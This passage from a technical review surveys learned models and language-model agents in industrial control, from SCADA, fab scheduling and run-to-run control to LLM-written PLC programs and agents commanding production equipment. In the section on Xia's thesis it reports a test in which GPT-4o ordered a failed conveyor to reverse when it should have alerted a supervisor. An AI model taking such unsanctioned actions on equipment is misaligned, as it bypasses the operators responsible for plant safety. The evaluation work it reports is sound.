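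### Commands to one plant or to many sites

The optimisers described so far write to the control system of a single plant or building. A DCS usually supervises one plant over a fast local network, and its operators can often send someone to look at the equipment within minutes. SCADA software can send commands over radio or telephone links to pumping stations, pipelines or substations hundreds of kilometres apart, and many of these sites have no staff.

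Suppose a water company's SCADA system sends pressure setpoints to 200 pumping stations every hour. A model that set one station 5 per cent too high would cause a local problem, but an error in an input shared by all the forecasts, such as temperature, could raise the pressure at all 200 in the same hour. If a radio link then failed, the local controller would typically hold the last setpoint it had received, even if it was wrong. Because the links are slow, a central model can choose hourly targets, but each site still needs its own PID loops and protective logic.

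None of the closed-loop systems described above is a documented case of a learned model issuing SCADA commands, though pipeline and water companies may well use such models. The closest is Luo and colleagues' agent, which controlled two sites from outside through their building management systems. It was configured separately for each site, and an operator had to enable AI control, so it was not yet a single model commanding a whole network.

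### Where learned controllers would run at Fermilab

Vendors rarely publish which decisions they leave to people. Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, has done so in unusual detail for its accelerators, where a single control system manages more than 500,000 devices, setpoints and readings. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk et al., 2026) describes what the laboratory needs before it can use machine learning routinely.

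Existing automation can be rated on a scale from 0, constant human control, to 4, very little human involvement. This scale is separate from the Purdue levels. Most of Fermilab's automation is at 1 or below, which covers manual changes to magnet currents, PID loops and scripts that follow a fixed procedure. At 2, software scans the beam and optimises settings as it goes, but such systems are mostly still in development and supervised by experts. When conditions drift beyond what a controller can handle, an expert still comes to the control room, measures the beam and enters new settings.

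Under the plan, learned models could run in two places. Central servers would host models that combine data from many systems, for example to keep beam losses low while raising beam power. Models that must respond in less than about 10 microseconds, or that need more data than the network can carry, would run on hardware next to the accelerator. Most of the beam-control uses on the laboratory's list would run centrally, but some, including the dampers that suppress beam instabilities, would not. All of these uses are proposals from interviews with staff, and the modernisation project will supply the data and tools rather than build the controllers.

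A model that runs next to the machine is harder to update. Engineers usually have to compress it to fit the hardware, check that the smaller version is still accurate, and repeat both steps after every retraining. The field device could send summary statistics to a central server so that operators can still monitor the model.

Miceli and colleagues propose that operators be able to pause and resume a model. More advanced models would also have a setting for how much they may do without an operator. Machine experts and the operations department would agree beforehand on what each automation should do, and two named owners would maintain it and answer calls when it goes wrong. Oversight software would prevent staff from running interacting automations at the same time. Two optimisers that each work well in tests can still undo each other's corrections when one steers the beam and the other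 focuses it.

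## Learned scheduling and planning in manufacturing operations and the enterprise

Commands at Level 3 concern jobs rather than flows and pressures. The manufacturing execution system (MES) tracks every batch in the plant and issues four main kinds of command. A dispatch list ranks the batches waiting for a machine. A recipe is the stored sequence of steps and setpoints for a product, and a recipe parameter, such as a heating time, changes how the machine treats a batch. A quality release lets a batch move to its next step. A maintenance work order sends a technician to a machine, often after taking it out of service.

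Many of the best-documented learned models at this level are used in chip factories, or fabs, which make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. At the memory maker Micron, a wafer goes through some 1,500 steps over several months, according to *Smart manufacturing at Micron* (Combe, 2025). People can't weigh every choice of what to process next, on which machine and for how long.

### A recipe change on its way to the machine

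Imagine a machine that deposits a thin film on wafers, which travel through the fab in lots of 25. The film has been coming out too thick, so software shortens the deposition time from 50 seconds to 49. At each step between the production order and the finished film, a person may or may not have to approve what happens:

| Step | What happens | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Release the order | The MES creates a job for 25 wafers | Production planner |
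| Choose the lot | The dispatching software puts the lot at the top of the machine's list | Shift supervisor, or the operator who picks from the list |
| Choose the recipe | The MES looks up the recipe for this product and machine | Process engineer, once per recipe version |
| Adjust the recipe | Control software changes 50 seconds to 49 | Process engineer, for every change or only for unusually large ones |
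| Download and start | The machine's controller receives the recipe and runs it | Operator at the machine |
| Release the lot | The MES sends the lot to its next step if the film meets the specification | Quality engineer |

In a highly automated fab, software performs most of these steps on its own. Engineers approve rules and ranges in advance instead of approving each command. For example, if an engineer allows deposition times between 45 and 55 seconds, the software can set 49 seconds without further approval. The machine's controller handles the value the same way whether a person typed it or a model computed it.

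Learned models have also taken over some of the inspection before a release. At the Singapore plant of the chip maker GlobalFoundries, a model called Atlas classifies defects in wafer images, traces them to a point on the line and recommends fixes, according to IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries Tames AI For Real Gains* (2026). Human reviewers used to skip images with five or fewer defects because those wafers had passed, but Atlas learns from every image with at least one defect. Its third version cut scrap by 20 per cent. People take about six months to become comfortable with Atlas in place of manual inspection. It is unclear whether a lot can move on without a person's signature.

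### Run-to-run control

The fourth step in the table is the work of run-to-run control, which makes one correction per batch. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, describe the standard method. It assumes a straight-line relationship:

output = a + b · input

Here the output is the film's thickness in nanometres, the input is the deposition time in seconds, and b is the thickness gained per second. The offset a drifts as the machine ages or after somebody services it. The software treats b as known and updates its estimate of a after each batch by exponential smoothing, with a weight ω between 0 and 1. It then solves for the next input:

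new a = ω · (measured output − b · input) + (1 − ω) · old a

next input = (target − new a) / b

Let the target be 100 nanometres, b be 2, ω be 0.5 and the first estimate of a be 0. The first input is then 50 seconds. If the film measures 104 nanometres, the new estimate of a is 0.5 · (104 − 100) + 0.5 · 0 = 2, and the next input is (100 − 2) / 2 = 49 seconds. If the true offset is 4 and stays there, the next few batches go like this:

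| Batch | Input (seconds) | Output (nanometres) | Updated estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 104 | 2 |
| 2 | 49 | 102 | 3 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 101 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 48.25 | 100.5 | 3.75 |

With ω at 1, the software would have corrected the whole error at once. But part of the error in the first batch, which came out at 104, could have been chance variation. If all of it was, the second batch comes out at 98 with ω at 0.5 and at 96 with ω at 1.

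Combining the two equations gives a change of input equal to the last error multiplied by −ω/b, which is −0.25 seconds per nanometre here. This makes the method equivalent to the integral term of a PID loop, calculated once per batch.

Like a PID loop, the method can become unstable. In the example it remains stable as long as an extra second actually adds less than four times the thickness that b predicts. According to the equations in Ai and colleagues' paper, that limit falls to three times if each measurement arrives one batch late, and it approaches two with long delays. Few engineers would get b that wrong, so the harm from delay is usually just that corrections come late. If measurements arrive three batches late, the first correction reaches the fifth batch, so four batches come out at 104 instead of only one.

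Fabs also run many products on one machine, which adds a further difficulty. Ai and colleagues found earlier that when a drifting machine returns to a product after a long break, the first batches can miss the target badly because the software is still using an old estimate of *a*.

AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, uses a learned model in place of a linear one. The model combines physics with past recipes and wafer measurements, and a reinforcement learning agent uses it to search for better recipes before anyone processes a real wafer. The software also adjusts the recipe for variations left by the previous manufacturing step, and corrects it again after each batch. Shanghai's industry commission (上海经信委) reports in *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026) that the system has gone into production on dozens of lines. Rework caused by poor control fell by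 30 to 50 per cent, and uniformity improved by more than 50 per cent on average.

The commission gives no baseline for either figure. It compares the system with controllers that engineers tune by hand, so some of the gains may come from correcting poor tuning. The system's place on the five-grade scale of authority is also unclear, because the commission calls its output a recipe recommendation but also describes a closed loop that updates the next batch's parameters. The output is a recommendation if an engineer accepts each recipe, and a setpoint otherwise.

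### Virtual metrology in place of a measurement

Fabs usually measure only a sample of their wafers, because measuring takes time and expensive instruments. Virtual metrology, the chip industry's version of a soft sensor, estimates the measurements for the rest from data the machine already records, such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and the light given off by the process. This estimate replaces "measured output" in the run-to-run equations. On the machine with the three-batch delay, a good estimate after the first batch would let the software correct the second.

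The Korean memory maker SK hynix has used Panoptes VM, software from Gauss Labs that estimates process results, in mass production since December 2022, first for thin-film deposition and later for etching. According to Asia Business Daily, SK hynix linked the estimates to advanced process control (APC), which in a fab generally means run-to-run recipe adjustment rather than the predictive control common in refineries. The newspaper's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports that by early 2024 the software had estimated results for more than 50 million wafers and process variation had improved by about 29 per cent, but it does not describe the comparison behind the 29 per cent.

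On its own, Panoptes VM only reports estimates. Its link to advanced process control (APC) lets those estimates change recipes, so errors in them affect the product, as with any soft sensor in a control loop.

Fabs therefore still need physical measurements and must decide how many to take. Han, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods*, propose a model that also calculates the uncertainty of each estimate, so that the fab can measure wafers when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. On a public dataset from a polishing process, the model tracked drift and maintained its performance with fewer measurements.

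Virtual metrology models, like other soft sensors, become less accurate as the plant changes. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Samsung, found that sensor readings crept upwards over time and target values rose from month to month. Their method, GRAPE, keeps one main model fixed and adds two small correctors that learn after every wafer. One adjusts the weight given to the drifting signals, and the other adds an offset based on recent errors in the same environment. On later data from two real processes, GRAPE did 6.1 and 10.1 per cent better than the strongest competing methods, averaged over three measures.

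In these tests, GRAPE received each wafer's true value right after estimating it. A fab that measures few wafers, and measures them late, would give the correctors much less data to learn from, so the advantage in production could be smaller.

### Learned dispatching

*Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) points out that a complete timetable for a fab would be out of date within minutes, since machines fail and processing times vary. Many fabs therefore use a dispatching rule, which scores the waiting lots whenever a machine becomes free and selects the one with the highest score.

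At Micron, the score is a weighted sum of several factors, and changing the weights can change which lot goes first. In a simplified example with two factors, urgency and whether the machine is already set up for the product, lot A has 0.9 for urgency and 0 for setup, and lot B has 0.4 and 1. If urgency has a weight of 0.7 and setup 0.3, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.58, so A goes first. With equal weights, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.70, so B goes first.

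Micron's engineers used to set these weights by hand. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes learned agents that choose them for each machine according to the work waiting there. At first the agents only suggested changes and predicted the results. Engineers then decided each shift whether to follow the suggestions, and eventually the agents ran on their own. This takes them from recommendation to roughly the setpoint grade. The weights resemble a controller's tuning constants, but the shop floor receives a sequence of jobs. A Micron keynote, listed by SEMICON Taiwan as *Micron's AI Transformation Journey*, also describes agents that tune scheduling parameters autonomously.

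Sood and colleagues found that more wafers passed through the bottleneck machines with the agents than with the engineers' weights. They published the gain only as a chart of individual shifts. Shifts with no improvement or a negative effect are plotted as zero because the system then returns to the engineers' settings, so the chart can't show whether the agents ever made a shift worse.

GlobalFoundries uses software from the same supplier, minds.ai, on top of a dispatching system it has run for more than two decades. The software predicts when a lot will finish and triggers dispatch of the next one so that the machine doesn't stand idle. Saving five minutes per lot frees 17 per cent of the machine's time if the process takes 30 minutes, but only 0.7 per cent if it takes 12 hours. The company tried the software on 100 machines in Malta, New York, then rolled it out at scale in Singapore in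 January 2025.

Seagate, which makes hard disk drives, linked a scheduler for its whole Springtown fab to local schedulers for groups of machines. The fab-wide scheduler used predicted waiting times to update lot priorities every few minutes. Automated dispatching also balanced the load better, because people had tended to favour machines near their workstations, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling*. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) describes an Applied Materials product in which an agent trains on MES data and passes a release plan to the fab's existing dispatcher, with fail-safes against catastrophic errors. The paper gives no results from production.

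Two groups have tested learned dispatching on simulations of real fabs. Stöckermann and colleagues, several of whom work at the chip maker Infineon, used data from an industrial fab with more than 1,000 machines. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) worked with the chip maker STMicroelectronics on *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*.

| Fab | Baseline | Result | Grade of authority |
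|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, in production | Weights set by engineers | More wafers through bottleneck machines, no average given | Setpoint, after a recommendation stage |
| GlobalFoundries, 100 machines | Presumably the dispatcher alone | 1.5% higher productivity | Setpoint |
| Seagate, whole fab | Not stated | 8.7% higher throughput | Probably setpoint |
| Stöckermann and colleagues, simulation | Rules tuned by experts | Up to 4% less lateness, up to 1% higher throughput | None |
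| Yeganeh and colleagues, simulation | First in, first out | 18% higher throughput | None |

Much of the 18 per cent gain comes from a weak baseline. In the same simulations, a simple rule that always picks the lot with the shortest processing time raised throughput by 13.9 per cent. The best learned agent beat that rule by less than 4 per cent, and the error ranges overlap. On a public model of a large fab, however, Stöckermann and colleagues found that the shortest-job rule finished 21 per cent fewer wafers than first-in-first-out. The learned policy raised throughput by about 1 per cent over rules that experts had tuned for a particular fab, which is close to the gain GlobalFoundries measured on real machines. Even a 1 per cent gain is worth a lot in a plant that costs millions of dollars a week.

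Learning is difficult because a dispatching choice may take weeks to show its effect. A standard reinforcement learning method, which updates the policy many times during a run, helped only on a toy fab with five machines. Stöckermann and colleagues did better by randomly changing a small network, simulating several weeks of production with each version, and adjusting the network towards the versions that did best.

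### Why predictive maintenance usually stops at advice

Maintenance models draw on much of the same plant data but rarely issue commands. Micron places microphones near pumps and robots, records their normal sound for several weeks and raises an alert when a new pitch appears. GlobalFoundries planned in early 2026 to test a model trained on five years of error logs. A technician enters the machine type and error code, and the model returns the most likely cause and fix. The company expects the model to add at least two percentage points of productive time over a couple of years.

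False alarms are one reason to have a person review a model's alerts before anyone acts on them. In a plant with 200 pumps, of which 2 will fail in the next 30 days, a model that catches 90 per cent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy pumps will raise about 12 alerts, about 10 of them for healthy pumps. Inspecting 12 pumps is cheap compared with an unexpected breakdown, but automatically shutting down 10 healthy ones could cost more than the failures. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a similar fictional case, a model meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and name premature replacement as its main risk.

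A maintenance warning from a learned model leaves time to consult someone before acting, and a person has to do the repair anyway. The model has more direct control over production if the manufacturing execution system (MES) removes a machine from service as soon as an alert arrives. The dispatcher then sends production lots to other machines, and each false alarm reduces capacity before a technician has inspected the machine.

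Results for maintenance alone are rare. Combe reports that Micron's machines were available 4 per cent more of the time, but that figure covers 2016 to 2025 and all of the company's AI in manufacturing.

### Forecasts that place orders

At Level 4, a demand forecast plays the part that a measurement plays in a control loop. The forecasting model might combine past sales with the season, prices and customers' orders to predict next month's sales. If a planner reads the forecast, it is a report. Business software can also connect it to purchasing through a simple rule:

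reorder point = forecast daily use · delivery time in days + safety stock

If a factory uses 20 tonnes of resin a day, waits 10 days for a delivery and keeps 60 tonnes in reserve, it reorders when its stock falls to 260 tonnes. When a learned model raises its forecast of daily use to 24 tonnes, the reorder point rises to 300 tonnes. With 280 tonnes in stock, the planning software then places an order today instead of tomorrow. The model's forecast triggers the purchase even though the model has no permission to buy anything.

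Refineries use planning programs to decide which crude oils to buy and how much of each product to make, aiming for the highest margin within the limits of the equipment and the market. Most of these programs use linear programming, which finds the best combination when every relationship is a straight line. Learned models can supply some of the inputs, such as demand, prices or the yields of an unfamiliar crude.

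A small forecast error can greatly change the plan that a linear program produces. Suppose a refinery can process 100,000 barrels of crude a day. Light crude earns 7 dollars a barrel, and half of each barrel becomes petrol. Heavy crude earns 6 dollars a barrel, and only 30 per cent becomes petrol. If the refinery can sell 45,000 barrels of petrol a day, the best plan is 75,000 barrels of light crude and 25,000 of heavy. If the sales forecast is 4 per cent higher, at 46,800 barrels, the best plan is 84,000 barrels of light crude and 16,000 of heavy, which cuts heavy crude purchases by 36 per cent. Planners can detect such large changes by running the program with several forecasts before they commit to a cargo.

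### Language-model agents in planning software

Unlike forecasting models, language models can also handle the correspondence around an order. Peak's *Agentic Inventory Management* describes a commercial agent that negotiates price, quantity and delivery with suppliers. It creates, changes and executes purchase orders automatically, and brings in a person when an order falls outside set limits. Blue Yonder, a supply chain software company, sells five agents, including one that detects mismatches between supply and demand and looks for their causes, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Supply Planning Into a Continuous, Autonomous System*. Many companies now connect their sales systems to their planning tools so closely that a change in demand reaches every later planning model within minutes.

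SAP's *Agentic AI in global supply chain* describes a route to more authority similar to the one at Micron. An agent first learns how a planner responds to a situation. If the planner has taken the same action nine times out of ten, the agent offers to take it. At the final stage, the agent acts with little or no human involvement. The nine-in-ten threshold measures agreement with the planner, so an agent could meet it by copying a bad habit. A software salesman quoted in the article calls full autonomy "still a work in progress".

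There is little public evidence that manufacturers have handed ordering over to software agents. The product descriptions show what the software can do, but there seem to be no cases from 2025 or 2026 that name a factory, the orders an agent placed without approval and the result. GlobalFoundries' dispatching is a better-documented example of learned software that changes production on its own. Intel's plans also start cautiously. *Wie Intel seine Chipfabriken auf KI-Agenten vorbereitet* (Christa, 2026) reports that the company wants agents to prepare decisions and optimise the flow of production, and also to assign jobs to robots.

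Simpler automatic ordering is probably much more common than the published cases suggest, because a reorder rule needs no language model and is not newsworthy. The purchasing managers' association ISM asks who is responsible when an automatic system exceeds its budget or buys during a price spike. ISM's *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies have to make purchasing authority explicit before they delegate it.

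### A 10 per cent forecast error on its way to a steam valve

The distillation column from the start shows how a forecast can move equipment that it has no connection to. Customers will buy 4,000 tonnes of the column's product next month, but a model forecasts 4,400. The company aims to hold half a month's sales in stock and has 2,000 tonnes. Its planning software calculates

production = forecast sales + target stock − present stock = 4,400 + 2,200 − 2,000 = 4,600 tonnes

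The error has grown from 10 to 15 per cent because the higher forecast also raised the stock target. The column can make only 4,300 tonnes a month, so the plan drops to that amount. A planner then notices that customers have booked fewer orders than the forecast implies and cuts the plan to 4,200 tonnes.

| Stage | Correct value | Actual value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast (Level 4) | 4,000 tonnes | 4,400 tonnes | +10% |
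| Calculated production | 4,000 tonnes | 4,600 tonnes | +15% |
| After the capacity limit | 4,000 tonnes | 4,300 tonnes | +7.5% |
| After the planner's cut | 4,000 tonnes | 4,200 tonnes | +5% |
| Daily schedule (Level 3) | 133 tonnes | 140 tonnes | +5% |
| Steam setpoint (Level 2) | 10.0 tonnes an hour | 10.5 tonnes an hour | +5% |

If steam use rises in proportion to output, the flow controller at Level 1 opens the steam valve until the reading reaches 10.5. No alarm sounds, because every command passed down to the controller is valid and 10.5 is an ordinary steam flow. Without the planner, the setpoint would have been 10.75.

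Sales come in at 4,000 tonnes, and the surplus 200 tonnes go into the tanks. If the next forecast is correct, the software subtracts the surplus from it and plans 3,800 tonnes, and the steam flow falls to 9.5 tonnes an hour. Over the two months the column makes the right total, but too much in the first month and too little in the second. If the company had left production alone whenever it held between 1,500 and 2,500 tonnes, the stock would have absorbed the error before it reached the column, which would have stayed at 4,000 tonnes throughout.

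The error may also spread to other companies. If purchasing software had ordered feedstock for the full 4,600 tonnes before anyone applied the capacity limit, the supplier would have received orders for 15 per cent more feedstock than usual. A supplier that assumed the increase would last, and kept half a month's sales in stock, would plan to make 22.5 per cent more. Supply chain researchers call this growth from one company to the next the bullwhip effect.

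## Engineering software and AI agents that act on several levels

The wrong sales forecast caused the steam valve to open too far, but it did not change the program in the flow controller. Engineers write such programs on an engineering workstation, usually an ordinary PC with the controller vendor's software. The workstation stores the plant's control programs, translates them into a form the controllers can run and downloads them over the network. A controller then runs its program in every scan until someone downloads another. A language model that writes the program therefore affects Level 1 without running there, and the controller keeps running the program after the workstation is switched off. On the five-grade scale, writing and downloading a new program counts as a change to the control program.

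Language-model agents work through a task by calling software tools and reading the results. Some download the program themselves, and others start conveyors or robots directly.

### From a request to a running program

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a program that fills a tank. The pump should start when the level falls below 20 per cent, stop at 80, and never run against a closed valve. The model answers with code, often in Structured Text, a standard PLC language that resembles Pascal. Several checks can follow before the code moves any water, and each catches different mistakes:

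| Step | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code uses a signal that nobody declared | The pump starts above 80 per cent instead of below 20 |
| Simulation | The pump starts while the valve is still opening | The real valve opens more slowly than the simulated one |
| Formal checking | A rare sequence of signals runs the pump against a closed valve | The pump runs dry, because nobody wrote a rule against it |
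| Human review | The request itself left out a hazard | Two lines deep in a long program are in the wrong order |
| Download and trial on the equipment | Someone has swapped the wires of two sensors | The program restarts badly after a power cut |

A simulation tries selected cases, while a formal checker tries to prove that a rule holds in every case. Twenty on/off inputs have about a million combinations in one scan and more than a trillion over two, which is too many to simulate in practice. A formal checker avoids trying them one by one by reasoning about large groups of cases at once. But it checks only the rule it is given. If "closed valve" in the rule means a valve the program has commanded to close, the proof doesn't cover a valve that has stuck shut.

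The download is normally the last point where a person can stop the program. Many controllers accept new logic while the process is running, so a mistake can reach the equipment almost immediately.

### How well language models write PLC programs

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across the models and four ways of using them, 84 per cent of the programs compiled, but only 72 per cent matched the reference after every scan. GPT-5.5 got 84 per cent of the tasks right with a single direct request for each.

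One of the failures involved a shift register, a row of memory bits that move along by one place at each step. Conveyor programs often use one to remember which parts on the belt are defective. The older model GPT-4o wrote the equivalent of these lines:

Q0 := D0; Q1 := Q0; Q2 := Q1; Q3 := Q2;

A PLC runs the lines in order, so by the time it copies Q0 into Q1, Q0 already holds the new value. If all four bits are 1 and a 0 arrives, the register should read 0111, but this program gives 0000. On a conveyor where 1 marks a defective part, three defective parts would lose their marks and move past the reject arm. The correct program has the same four lines in reverse order. In the benchmark, a reset two scans later made the outputs agree again, so a test that checked only the final state would have passed the program.

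Such brief errors are common. Chen and colleagues studied 157 programs that compiled but misbehaved, and found that checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of them, while checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. The models also did worse on longer programs, getting 87 per cent right when the reference program had at most 20 lines but 49 per cent when it had more than 80. Control programs in real plants can run to thousands of lines, though engineers divide them into smaller blocks.

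Automatic checks can filter out some bad programs. Chen and colleagues had each model write five programs and a set of tests, then chose the program that did best on the tests. This raised the success rate from 75 to 83 per cent. But automatic checks also accept some bad programs and reject some good ones. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent whose programs must pass checks of their specification, compilation and behaviour before delivery. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the agent with GPT-4o, its checks accepted 75 programs, 6 of which failed the scan-by-scan test, and rejected 42 that passed it.

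#### Programs that have to move something

A program can produce the outputs its author intended and still fail because the equipment responds differently. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects generated programs to simulated machines. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift without checking that the gripper is holding the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slightly more slowly than usual, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

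The benchmark has 100 tasks, each tested under several operating conditions. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks several functions within one job, and hard tasks several independent jobs that share equipment. GPT-5.5 had these results:

| Tasks | Difficulty | Task completed | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and positioning devices | Easy | 73% | 2% |
| | Medium | 76% | 7% |
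| | Hard | 16% | 65% |
| Handling workpieces | Easy | 98% | 0% |
| | Medium | 93% | 2% |
| | Hard | 28% | 32% |

The two rates can overlap, since a program may finish its task but break a safety rule. The drop on hard tasks suggests that the models' main weakness is coordination. They can usually write the steps of one job, but often fail to make it wait for another job that is using the same machine.

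Kim and colleagues also tested four workflows that add verification, and found no consistent improvement. In one case, a program had to pass a workpiece to a receiver and waited for the receiver to confirm receipt before letting go. The receiver could only confirm after the program had let go, so both waited forever. The verification missed this error because the workflow had written the rules for its own checks, and those rules contained the same mistake. A person who writes the rules independently of the code would be more likely to notice it.

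Neither benchmark used a physical PLC or real machinery, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated machines with measurements from real ones. The rates may also understate what a good engineering setup can do now. In the direct test, each model wrote three independent programs for each task without any feedback from the simulated machines. Newer models that can use such feedback to revise their code would probably score higher.

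### Designing and tuning a control loop

Most of these tasks are sequences of on/off steps. A continuous process also needs someone to decide which valve should control which measurement, and how strongly. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) gave this job to GPT-5.4 for a simulated gas preheater, a vessel in which an electric heater warms flowing gas. The controller must adjust the outlet flow and the heat to hold the pressure and temperature steady while the incoming gas varies.

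The language model worked through a fixed series of programming tasks. It put all the variables on a common scale, changed each input in the simulation to see which outputs responded, paired inputs with outputs, and wrote the controller, the simulation and a tuning program. After each task, the workflow checked that the new file was valid code, loaded properly and contained the required functions. If a check failed, the workflow sent the error back to the model to fix.

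The model paired outlet flow with pressure and heat with temperature. This makes physical sense:

dm/dt = inflow − outflow, and P = m · R · T / V

Here m is the mass of gas in the vessel, P its pressure, T its temperature, V the volume and R a constant for the gas. Outlet flow changes the mass and so the pressure. Heat changes the temperature directly but also affects the pressure, so the two loops disturb each other somewhat. Each loop uses PI control (PID without the derivative term) and feedforward, which reacts to a measured disturbance before it causes an error. For example, if the inflow rises by 10 kilograms a second, feedforward can raise the outflow by the same amount before the pressure changes.

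The tuning program then tried 55 sets of constants, choosing each new set based on the earlier results. It scored each set by multiplying the average error by the largest error, and cut this score by 26.5 per cent. The baseline was the workflow's initial guess, which used the same constants for both loops. An engineer's initial design might have had a much lower score.

The largest error in the score stayed at about 0.100 because the test scenario suddenly moves setpoints by 0.1 on the common scale, which creates an error of that size before any controller can react. The whole improvement therefore came from the average error. Unlike MPC with its λ term, the score also did not penalize large movements of the outlet flow or heater. The tuner raised the pressure loop's gain to the highest value allowed, and the controller's outputs moved more than before, which could wear out a real valve faster.

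Luna Rueda and colleagues present the work as a feasibility test, with one process, one language model and one run. Their automatic checks confirm that the files work together but can't guarantee that the loops stay stable when the process changes. The controller also lacks protection against windup, the build-up of the integral term while a valve is at its limit. Even so, the language model did a good deal of work that a control engineer would usually do, and an engineer could inspect the result before using it.

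### AI as the architect of the control program

In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen propose control systems built around agents that interpret a task, write the control program, deploy it, monitor it and rewrite it when requirements change. They want to remove most of the manual steps between the request and the running program.

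The demonstration used a sorting line. In the first task, a robot arm moved one type of product from a conveyor to storage. In the second, several types arrived, and a vision model had to tell them apart. An agent using the language model DeepSeek V4 wrote the program for the first task, sent it to a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and started it. The agent then modified the program for the second task and deployed it again. Nobody intervened after each prompt was submitted.

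However, three coloured LEDs stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. An LED lights up as soon as the program switches its pin on, so every command succeeds at once, with no chance of a failure like the gripper leaving a workpiece behind. The prompts also contained the control logic and the wiring, so the agent only had to translate an existing design into a program. Liu and colleagues' plan includes testing on a digital twin before deployment, but their list of completed steps goes straight from writing the program to deploying it.

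#### Is it safer for AI to write the program than to run the process?

Liu and colleagues argue that direct real-time control by AI is too risky, and that AI should instead act as a "control architect" that writes deterministic programs, which always give the same outputs for the same inputs and stored values. This has real advantages over having a language model pick each valve movement. Engineers can read the program, simulate it and prove properties of it before it runs, and the controller never has to wait for a language model to answer.

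But a deterministic program can be wrong every time. The faulty shift register loses the marks whenever the same signals arrive. This makes the mistake easier to reproduce in a test, so the argument depends on someone testing the program before it is downloaded. In the demonstration, the agent wrote the program and downloaded it without a check.

The second sorting task also weakens the distinction. While the line is running, the program queries the vision model for the product's colour and uses the result to choose where the arm goes. The rest of the program's logic is fixed, but a learned model still determines the destination, as it does in a system with a camera and a reject arm.

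The agent's role also depends on how often it rewrites the program. An agent that writes a steam controller once a year is doing an engineer's job. If it reads the column's measurements and rewrites the setpoint in the program every ten minutes, it is doing the job of MPC. The agent and the column then form a feedback loop that could become unstable, even though each version of the program is deterministic. The architect approach is therefore most convincing for programs that stay unchanged long enough for someone to check them properly.

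### Agents that give commands to machines

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes language model agents that command equipment while it runs. The agents are for a real laboratory production line with modules for transport, production, testing and storage.

A digital twin connects the agents to the line. It describes the state of the machines in text and provides functions that the agents can call. When a user types a request, a manager agent turns it into a sequence of module skills, such as transporting a workpiece. Operator agents then break each skill into functions of individual devices, such as running a conveyor or moving a robot arm. A request can therefore pass from production planning down to individual machines without anyone writing a program. The agents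 can only call functions that the twin provides, so the engineer who sets up the twin decides much of what the agents can do.

In a test of 50 requests, 88 per cent of the plans ran without error and did what the user wanted. The test used the language model text-davinci-003, which is very old by 2026 standards.

A later version reacts to events instead of making a full plan. When a sensor detects a workpiece, for instance, an agent decides to read its identification tag. GPT-4o chose the correct command in 81 of 100 test cases. It got all the routine cases right but only 41 per cent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one test case, a conveyor had failed to move forward, and the model under test ordered it to run in reverse, in case that cleared a jam, when it should have alerted a supervisor.

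Xia then trained the models further on examples of events and correct commands, and GPT-4o got all 100 cases right. The results imply that about 32 of these were exceptions. With no errors in 32 cases, the true error rate on exceptions could still be as high as 9 per cent. It could be higher if later exceptions differ from the tested ones, which they may, since exceptions are hard to list in advance. Xia also warns that such training changes how a model responds to every input, and recommends it only where engineers know what inputs to expect. People supervised the experiments, and the thesis treats the agents as assistants whose decisions need human oversight.

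### Common interfaces to equipment

Xia's agents depend on functions built for that particular line. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a more general connection. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, began developing the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a US biology institute. The company opened the preview on 27 August 2026 as its first move into physical AI, according to Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026).

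The standard gives each device a driver with simple commands to read or write a value, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Users supply much of this information in ordinary language, by writing it themselves or by answering an agent's questions. An agent can therefore operate a device it has never encountered, but it depends on the user having remembered the relevant hazards.

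How much authority an agent has depends on which value it writes. A target temperature is a setpoint, while the position of a motor may be a direct output. For work that is too fast or too long for step-by-step reasoning, the agent can write a script that runs the devices on its own. In one test, Claude first controlled a laser directly, repeatedly adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera until it understood the effect. It then wrote a deterministic script that aligns the laser with a single command. At QuEra, which makes quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help.

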